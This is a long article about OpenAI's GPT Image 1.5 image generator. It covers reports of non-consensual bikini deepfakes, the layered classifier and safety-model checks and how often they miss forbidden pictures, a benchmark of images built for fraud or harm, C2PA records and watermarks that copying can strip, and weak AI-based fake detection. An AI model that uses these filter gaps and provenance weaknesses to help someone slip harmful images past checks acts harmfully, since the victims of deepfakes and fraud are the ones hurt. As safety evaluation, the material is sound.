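Within days of the relaunch, on 24 December 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarised an investigation by WIRED. People were using mainstream chatbots, including OpenAI's, to turn photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without their consent. In WIRED's own limited tests, basic requests in English still worked.

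This is weak evidence about GPT Image 1.5 in particular. The one exchange Mwende describes in detail involved Google's Gemini, and the article does not identify the OpenAI image model. Some of the pictures may have come from GPT Image 1, so the article cannot show that the new model made this abuse easier.

OpenAI told WIRED that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some of its limits on non-sexual images of adult bodies. It also said that its rules forbid altering another person's likeness without consent, and that it acts against people who make explicit deepfakes, for example by banning their accounts.

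Those two rules are hard to enforce together. A picture of a woman in a bikini can comply with a rule about nudity and still be abusive because she never agreed to it. A filter can detect nudity but cannot determine whether she consented. OpenAI can ban an account afterwards, but the picture may already be circulating by then.

### Checks before and after generation

OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT Image 1.5. Its launch post credits 22 people for work on safety, integrity, policy and trust, but has no section on misuse. For GPT Image 1, OpenAI published a system card addendum in March 2025, which said the generator drew on existing safety infrastructure and on lessons from DALL·E and Sora, its video model. Two later versions of ChatGPT's image feature, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, have system cards, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page, which lists its recent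 safety publications, also includes one for Images 2.6.

The PDF edition of the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), mentions both earlier generations on its first page. It links to a system card for GPT-4o image generation, but only to the launch post for 1.5.

That later card is also the nearest thing to a description of GPT Image 1.5's safeguards. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on 21 April, the company writes that it built the new safeguards on the same foundations as its "ChatGPT Images 1.5 safety stack" and added to them. A safety stack is the set of checks that surround a model. The card describes three:

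1. Before a request reaches the image model, classifiers decide whether it breaks OpenAI's rules. A classifier is an AI model that sorts things into categories, here allowed and forbidden requests.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, checks all the text and pictures that go into the image generator.
3. The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

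The second check matters most for editing. "Change the words on the sign" is harmless if the photograph shows a shop front but may not be if it shows a politician at a rally, and only a check of the words and picture together can distinguish the two. The third check covers innocent-looking requests that still produce forbidden pictures.

GPT Image 1.5 almost certainly had some version of these checks, because OpenAI says it has used text and image classifiers since the March 2025 launch. OpenAI does not give a date for the safety reasoning model or say how well that model worked in December.

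OpenAI added at least one new safeguard in April 2026, a biological safety policy specifically for images, which it applied to all inputs to and outputs from Images 2.0. It wrote the policy after prompting the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and, in limited cases, found them accurate enough to be of potential help. OpenAI has not reported a similar test of GPT Image 1.5, which could already fill a page with mostly correct English text.

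### A test of the next model

OpenAI also tested how well the checks worked with Images 2.0. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in all the categories it tracks, including violence and sexual content. It then ran an automated judge on each picture ten times and used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke its rules.

OpenAI ran the test in standard mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures at first that OpenAI reran the prompts to collect more.

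| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The filters look much worse in thinking mode, where they missed one forbidden picture in eight. But users would have seen about the same share of forbidden pictures in either mode:

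share shown to users = share that broke the rules × share missed

Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

In thinking mode, the model often responded to harmful requests with safe pictures, so the filters had fewer forbidden pictures to catch, but the remaining ones were probably harder to detect.

Requests that got past one check were also a little more likely to get past the other. In standard mode, both checks missed 27 of the 685 pictures, compared with about 20 if their mistakes had been independent. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed.

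These results don't show how GPT Image 1.5 would perform on the same tests. The 22.0% depends on how readily Images 2.0 draws what a harmful prompt describes, and the 96.1% depends on filters that OpenAI says it has kept improving. An older model might have drawn fewer convincing forbidden pictures, but older filters might have missed more of them. OpenAI has published neither figure for GPT Image 1.5, so it is unknown whether its results would be better or worse.

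OpenAI later changed the test, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a new result for Images 2.0 as the baseline for its successor. On the changed test, users would have seen an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the adversarial prompts, nearly twice the earlier share.

That second test breaks the results down by subject. For sexual content, Images 2.0 produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of the prompts. The filters blocked another 87.6%, and 2.07% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. Almost all the protection in this category therefore came from the filters rather than the model.

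The filters did less well with "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing". They blocked 9.8% of those prompts and let through unsafe pictures for 2.45%, so they missed about one unsafe case in five, compared with one in 43 for sexual content. The comparison is rough, because the percentages are consistent with only six unsafe pictures from 245 prompts. But nudity may well be easier for a filter to recognise than a picture whose harm depends on how someone uses it.

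### Pictures that look harmless

A fake receipt can help a scammer even though it contains nothing shocking. Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) described a test in which GPT Image 1, then new, produced plausible receipts, job offers and social media advertisements for Bitcoin investments. GPT Image 1.5 was much better at writing English text, which is most of what such fakes need.

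In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven image generators, including GPT Image 1.5, on requests of this kind. They use "functional visual harm" to mean the risk that comes from what a picture enables people to do rather than from what it shows. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster, drawn in a style for children, that gives unsafe advice about medicines.

The benchmark covers five ways in which a picture can help someone cause harm:

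- guiding a dangerous action
- fabricating evidence, such as a record or credential
- imitating a digital interface
- borrowing the authority of an institution or profession
- making harmful content more persuasive

It also covers ten subject areas, ranging from physical hazards and false health advice to financial fraud, disinformation and sexual exploitation.

Zhu and colleagues used AI agents running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to write the prompts. One agent chose a combination of function and subject, another invented a concrete situation, a third turned it into a request for a picture, and a fourth approved the request, returned it for revision or discarded it. Five people then reviewed each remaining prompt, and 669 prompts received the required four or more approvals. The reviewers checked that each prompt had a clear harmful purpose, so that ambiguity in the request could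 not excuse a model's compliance.

Three AI judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, scored the pictures from 1 to 5. "Harm realisation" measures how completely a picture contains the harmful material requested in the prompt. "Usability" measures how well the picture would serve the harmful purpose, which depends partly on whether people can read and understand it. To check the judges, Zhu and colleagues had people rate 300 of the pictures, with three raters for each. The rank correlations between human and automated scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, and the average difference was at most 0.35 points.

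The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | Requests refused | Harm realisation | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Nano Banana | 2.69% | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

GPT Image 1.5 refused 24 of the 669 prompts (3.59%), the second-highest rate among the eleven models. The average was 2.45%, or about 16 prompts, so the difference was small.

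It also had the second-highest score for harm realisation, with 91.69% of its pictures scoring above 4. Excluding technical failures, about 88 of every 100 harmful requests led to a picture that largely fulfilled the harmful aim. For Wan 2.7 Image, a model from China that hardly ever refused, the figure was about 17.

Wan was less dangerous here because it made worse pictures. Features that users wanted from GPT Image 1.5, such as legible lettering and accurate instruction-following, also made its harmful pictures more useful. Refusal rates can be compared fairly only between models that would have made equally good pictures.

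OpenAI's own results look much better, but its test measured something different. OpenAI found that 99.1% of the adversarial attempts with Images 2.0 ended safely in standard mode, yet GPT Image 2, the model behind it, refused only one in nineteen of the FVH-Bench requests. OpenAI's judge checked for pictures that broke the company's policies in any category. Zhu and colleagues chose only requests with a harmful function and scored how well the pictures served that function, so safeguards could do well on OpenAI's test and still miss most of the requests in FVH-Bench.

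Requests like these are also hard to police, because a film-maker may need a fake document and a bank may want to show customers what a scam looks like. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested how well existing detectors could separate 500 harmful pictures from 200 harmless ones in the same formats. Detectors built to check images found between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 found 62.6% when they gave it a general safety policy and asked for a verdict.

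They then split the question into four checks for each of the five functions: whether the picture contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visual design supported it, and whether the context made it harmless. With this method, GPT-5.4 flagged 90.8% of the harmful pictures and none of the 200 harmless ones. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean many refusals for a popular product. Even so, better screening seems to have been possible.

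Newer OpenAI models have had similar problems. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that the company's latest generator, when tested, produced pictures supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. Notebookcheck describes a fake news item, apparently made with ChatGPT, that circulated in Germany in late July under the name of the television news programme *Tagesschau*. Both cases date from after OpenAI had replaced GPT Image 1.5 in ChatGPT, so they are stronger evidence that the problem has persisted than of how this model behaves.

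### Signed records and watermarks

Filters stop some fakes before anyone sees them. For the rest, viewers need some way to find out where a picture came from.

One method is C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops the standard. The program that makes a picture also records how it was made. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data that changes if the data change, and signs the whole record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public certificate, then recalculate the hash to check that the record belongs to the picture.

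A valid record is strong evidence of an image's origin, because a forger would need the company's secret key. But the record is stored in the file alongside the pixels and is easy to lose by accident. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and a website or editing program may discard the record when it saves a new copy. A picture without C2PA metadata may be a photograph, a generated image that has lost its record, or the work of a program that never added one.

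A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to an image's pixels. People do not notice the changes, but a matching detector can find them. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind says its watermark, SynthID, also survives cropping and compression, although later research has found that even basic alterations can weaken it. A watermark usually carries less information than a C2PA record, and the public can read it only if the company provides a way. The two methods work well together because ordinary copying that destroys one may leave the other intact.

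GPT Image 1.5 probably had C2PA metadata but no invisible watermark. The launch post mentions neither, but in the Images 2.0 card OpenAI called C2PA a "continued commitment" and listed an invisible watermark among its expanded tools. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added SynthID to pictures from ChatGPT, the API and its coding agent, Codex.

People can now upload a picture to an OpenAI tool that checks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. The tool would probably find neither in a December 2025 screenshot of a GPT Image 1.5 picture, just as it would find neither in a genuine photograph.

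### AI models as detectors

Without metadata or a watermark, a viewer can only look for flaws in the picture itself. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could do this for faces. The test used 50 real portraits and 50 generated by each of seven image models, including GPT Image 1.5. The prompts described people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds in ordinary photographic settings, such as a woman in her fifties beside a window.

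Six AI models acted as detectors: three from OpenAI, two from Google and one from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In the first experiment, each detector classified one picture at a time as real or fake. In the second, it received a real portrait and a generated one side by side and had to identify the fake. Random guessing would be right half the time in both experiments.

| Image model | One picture | Real and fake together |
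|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT Image 1 | 66.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 43.6% |

The percentages are averages over the six detectors. For GPT Image 1.5, the detectors were right 54.5% of the time with single pictures and 44.3% with pairs, where they mistook the real person for the fake more often than not. With just 50 pictures from each model, a few unusually convincing faces could move an average by several points, so the safer conclusion is that the detectors did no better than guessing. They did better on GPT Image 1 in both experiments, which fits OpenAI's claim that the newer model's pictures looked more natural.

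Accuracy varied widely between detectors. GPT-5.2, the best overall, was right 72.1% of the time on single pictures from GPT Image 1.5, while the older GPT-4o was right 37.9% of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 62.1% with pairs. In a smaller experiment, four of the six detectors called the same GPT Image 1.5 portrait real in all five attempts. Inconsistently blurred hair and an implausible background led GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to recognise it as generated.

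A newsroom could not rely on a detector that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Salamon and colleagues report their main results by image model and give no separate error rate for real photographs. That rate would matter to someone accused of posting a fake. The study did not compare the detectors with people, and the real portraits came from a public collection that may have been in some of the detectors' training data.

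The test conditions were favourable because the pictures were clean, high-quality portraits. Fakes on social media have often been compressed and cropped, which can hide the flaws that a detector looks for. Every fake in the study was a wholly invented face made from a written prompt, so the study did not cover edits of real photographs, which GPT Image 1.5's improved preservation made easier. In such an edit, the face and setting may closely match a genuine photograph, and a changed coat or sign may be the only thing to detect.

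## Successors and the end of the model, April to December 2026

GPT Image 1.5 stayed at or near the top of the public rankings for about four months. Google overtook it with a model at half the price, and on 21 April 2026 OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with Images 2.0. In June OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT Image 1.5 from the API on 1 December, just under a year after its release.

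### Nano Banana 2 and Images 2.0

Google released Nano Banana 2, officially Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, in February 2026. Artificial Analysis lists it at $67 per thousand images, about half the price of Nano Banana Pro or GPT Image 1.5, and voters there slightly prefer it to both. After its December price cut, OpenAI had matched Google on price for only two months.

By April, Nano Banana 2 was also ahead of GPT Image 1.5 on LMArena, by then renamed Arena. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI and Google had been trading first place there by small margins for most of the year.

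ChatGPT Images 2.0 ended that contest for a while. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two modes for the new model, which developers call gpt-image-2. Everyone got an instant mode with better lettering and editing. Paying subscribers also got a thinking mode, which can search the web, plan the layout, reason about how the parts of the picture relate, and check the result.

GPT Image 1.5 may already have done a simpler form of planning in the unseen text it generated for each picture, but web search was clearly new. In December, Willison had to tell ChatGPT to look up more information before it tried his infographic again. Thinking mode can search as part of the original request, which also helps with recent events because the model's own knowledge stops at December 2025.

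Thinking mode could also produce up to eight pictures from one prompt and keep the same characters and objects in all of them. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) contrasts these sets with the single, disconnected pictures of earlier generators. Someone making a storyboard with GPT Image 1.5 had to request each frame separately, and a character's face could change from one frame to the next.

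OpenAI remained secretive about the design. The Next Web reported that the company called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and declined to tell reporters whether the model used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture.

### A lead of 242 points

Within 12 hours of its launch, Images 2.0 had an Arena score of 1512, which was 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 and the largest lead the site had recorded. The usual formula for arena scores gives:

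P(Images 2.0 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−242/400)) ≈ 80%

GPT Image 1.5's 29-point lead over Nano Banana Pro in December 2025 corresponded to an expected win rate of only 54%. GPT Image 1.5 and Images 2.0 both ranked first, but only Images 2.0 had a lead that an ordinary user would be likely to notice after trying a few prompts.

A score from the first 12 hours may be too high. GPT Image 1.5's score fell 16 points between December and February, but Images 2.0 would still have had a predicted preference of 79% after a fall of that size.

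GPT Image 2 had a much smaller lead at Artificial Analysis. Voters there put it 47 points ahead of Nano Banana 2, which implies that it would be preferred 57% of the time. Both scores rest on thousands of votes, so chance cannot explain the difference between 57% and 80%. The two sites use different voters and prompts, and the size of the lead evidently depends heavily on both.

### More precise, and faster again

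OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September and Images 2.6 on 4 November. Both times it promised more precise edits and faster generation, which had also been its main promises in December 2025.

In September OpenAI said Images 2.5 was better at changing only what the user asked for, and promised that repeated edits would no longer degrade the picture. Developers got a faster version for most purposes, Flare, and a slower one with tighter control over edits, Sunburst. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) again described greater precision, with characters, products and brand details staying consistent, and announced short GIF animations.

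OpenAI was still working on the gradual drift that users had noticed in GPT Image 1, so GPT Image 1.5 had not solved the problem, though it may have improved on its predecessor. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) noted that AI image generators had struggled to keep people and pets looking like themselves, and found Images 2.5 much better at this in early tests.

Willison gave Sunburst a line chart of OpenAI's spending on coding agents and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The title and axis labels in the result were readable. This kind of edit is a demanding test because even a slight shift in a line changes the data, and a reader would have to compare the original and edited lines closely to notice.

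OpenAI's speed claims are hard to combine. It said that Images 2.5 cut waiting time by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0. It then described Images 2.6 as "50% faster than before", which could mean that a picture takes half as long or two-thirds as long. Neither figure is a comparison with GPT Image 1.5. In November, OpenAI did give one actual time, as little as six seconds for a low-quality picture from the Flare version.

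OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion in November, compared with 700 million in the first week of the March 2025 generator. The later figures include images made through the API, so the comparison overstates the growth within ChatGPT. OpenAI did not break down the totals by model, so they do not show how many people were still using GPT Image 1.5.

### Ninth for new pictures, twelfth for edits

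An Artificial Analysis ranking from September or early October 2026 compares GPT Image 1.5 with its successors. It lists Images 2.5 among the models added in the previous month and does not yet include 2.6.

GPT Image 1.5 scored 1105 for new pictures on Artificial Analysis. This score is not directly comparable with its 1272 points in December 2025, because the site has since adopted a new scale that fixes the model Flux.2 [dev] at 1000 points. According to its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the site now recruits voters through Prolific, which finds study participants, but still counts public votes from before 1 January 2026.

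| Model | Released | New pictures | Edits | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 1181 | $210.70 |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 1171 | 1122 | $211 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | 1124 | 1108 | $67 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 1105 | 1102 | $133 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1100 | 1099 | $134 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1010 | 982 | $167 |

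GPT Image 1.5 ranked ninth for new pictures and twelfth for edits. Every model ahead of it came out in 2026. With a new set of voters, it was still nearly tied with Nano Banana Pro, as it had been the previous winter. It led by five points for new pictures and three for edits, with margins of error of eight or nine points.

Judging by the editing scores, Images 2.0 improved editing less than its launch suggested. GPT Image 2 was 66 points ahead of GPT Image 1.5 for new pictures but only 20 ahead for edits, which predicts that voters would prefer its edits 53% of the time. Sunburst then added 59 points for edits and 24 for new pictures. These votes suggest that GPT Image 1.5 remained competitive at editing until the autumn, and that OpenAI's September promise of better editing was at least partly met.

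GPT Image 1.5 had fallen further behind on price. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash matched its score for new pictures at $19.50 per thousand, about a seventh of the price, and Meta's Muse Image scored slightly higher at $10 per thousand.

The two versions of Images 2.5 ranked first and second on Arena in September, just ahead of GPT Image 2, though The Rundown AI cautioned that the new entries were preliminary.

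### Notice in June, removal in December

OpenAI told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove gpt-image-1.5 from the API on 1 December, together with chatgpt-image-latest and gpt-image-1-mini, a smaller version of the previous model. That summer, OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 in its *Deprecations* page as the replacement for all three. By mid-November it was recommending gpt-image-2.6-sunburst or gpt-image-2.6-flare instead, because gpt-image-2 was also due to be removed.

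| Model | Released | Notice | Shutdown date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | September 2023 | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | about 32 months |
| GPT Image 1 (API) | 23 April 2025 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 18 months |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 16 December 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 11½ months |
| GPT Image 2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | under 10 months |

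OpenAI shut down DALL·E 2 on the same day as DALL·E 3. Each model in the table had a shorter life than the one before it, and the notice periods became shorter too. Developers using GPT Image 1.5 got six months' notice, which was then OpenAI's minimum for generally available models. OpenAI has since moved image models into a group with a three-month minimum, and it gave users of GPT Image 2 only that minimum.

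Two days before the 1 December shutdown date, oaoage checked it against OpenAI's own schedule for *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of model retirements, and found it unchanged. The shutdown therefore probably went ahead, but the schedule does not prove that it did. OpenAI's dates seem to have slipped before. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that another model, codex-mini-latest, still worked four days after its expected shutdown on 16 January 2026. OpenAI now gives that model's shutdown date as 12 February.

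A shutdown only stops the standard API from accepting requests for a model. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, had a later retirement date for GPT Image 1.5. A GitHub page that tracks Microsoft's hosted models listed the date as "no earlier than" 16 December 2026 and named no replacement. That entry dates from 19 May, two weeks before OpenAI's notice, so Microsoft may have changed its plans. If it did not, its customers could still use the model in early December.

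OpenAI's schedule covers only the API, so it does not show what happened to the custom GPT that kept the older ChatGPT Images available. That custom GPT ran GPT Image 1, so even if it still works, it would not give anyone access to GPT Image 1.5.

### Developers who had to move

A developer can change the model name in a program in a minute, but checking that the new model is a suitable replacement takes longer because the same prompt may produce a different style, layout or face. OpenAI advises running typical requests on both models and comparing the images, waiting time and cost before switching.

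GPT Image 2 could cost considerably more to use than GPT Image 1.5. At the settings Artificial Analysis used, 10,000 square pictures cost about $2,110 with GPT Image 2 and $1,330 with GPT Image 1.5. The newer model's price for image output was lower, at $30 per million tokens instead of $32, so it must have used more tokens per picture. At that price, 21.1 cents per picture pays for about 7,000 tokens, compared with 4,160 for a high-quality square picture from GPT Image 1.5. Some developers could save money by choosing a lower quality setting, especially for pictures with a lot of text, which GPT Image 2 rendered very well even at its lowest setting.

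A business that followed every OpenAI recommendation could have faced three migrations between May 2026 and February 2027. Shortly before DALL·E closed, OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* directed developers to gpt-image-1.5 or gpt-image-1-mini, which it called "our latest flagship models". Three weeks after the DALL·E shutdown, OpenAI announced the end of both models. Developers who then followed its June recommendation to use gpt-image-2 received another notice in November.

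Some developers also doubted that a newer model could replace an older one. In *OpenAI is making a huge mistake by deprecating DALL-E-3*, a forum user compared DALL·E 3 with GPT Image 1 on a prompt for a majestic dragon above a green valley. The user called GPT Image 1 a great model but complained that it could not do what DALL·E 3 did. A higher arena score does little to help someone who needs new illustrations to match earlier ones in a series.

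### Results that nobody can rerun

Researchers need the old model itself, so a better one cannot replace it. The dated version that OpenAI offered does not help, because outside researchers cannot download a copy to run after OpenAI withdraws the model.

Published scores and saved pictures remain useful. Other researchers can regrade a benchmark's saved pictures with a different automated judge or with people to check whether the original judge was biased. But without access to the model, nobody can try a new prompt or collect a larger sample. The study of fake portraits, for instance, had only 50 faces from GPT Image 1.5. Two of the main benchmark studies did not state which quality setting they used, and other groups can no longer rerun the prompts at each setting to see how much it mattered.

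OpenAI's claim of "up to 4x faster" has the same difficulty. Testing it requires timing GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 1.5 on the same prompts and settings, and 22 October 2026 was the last day OpenAI planned to offer both through its standard API.
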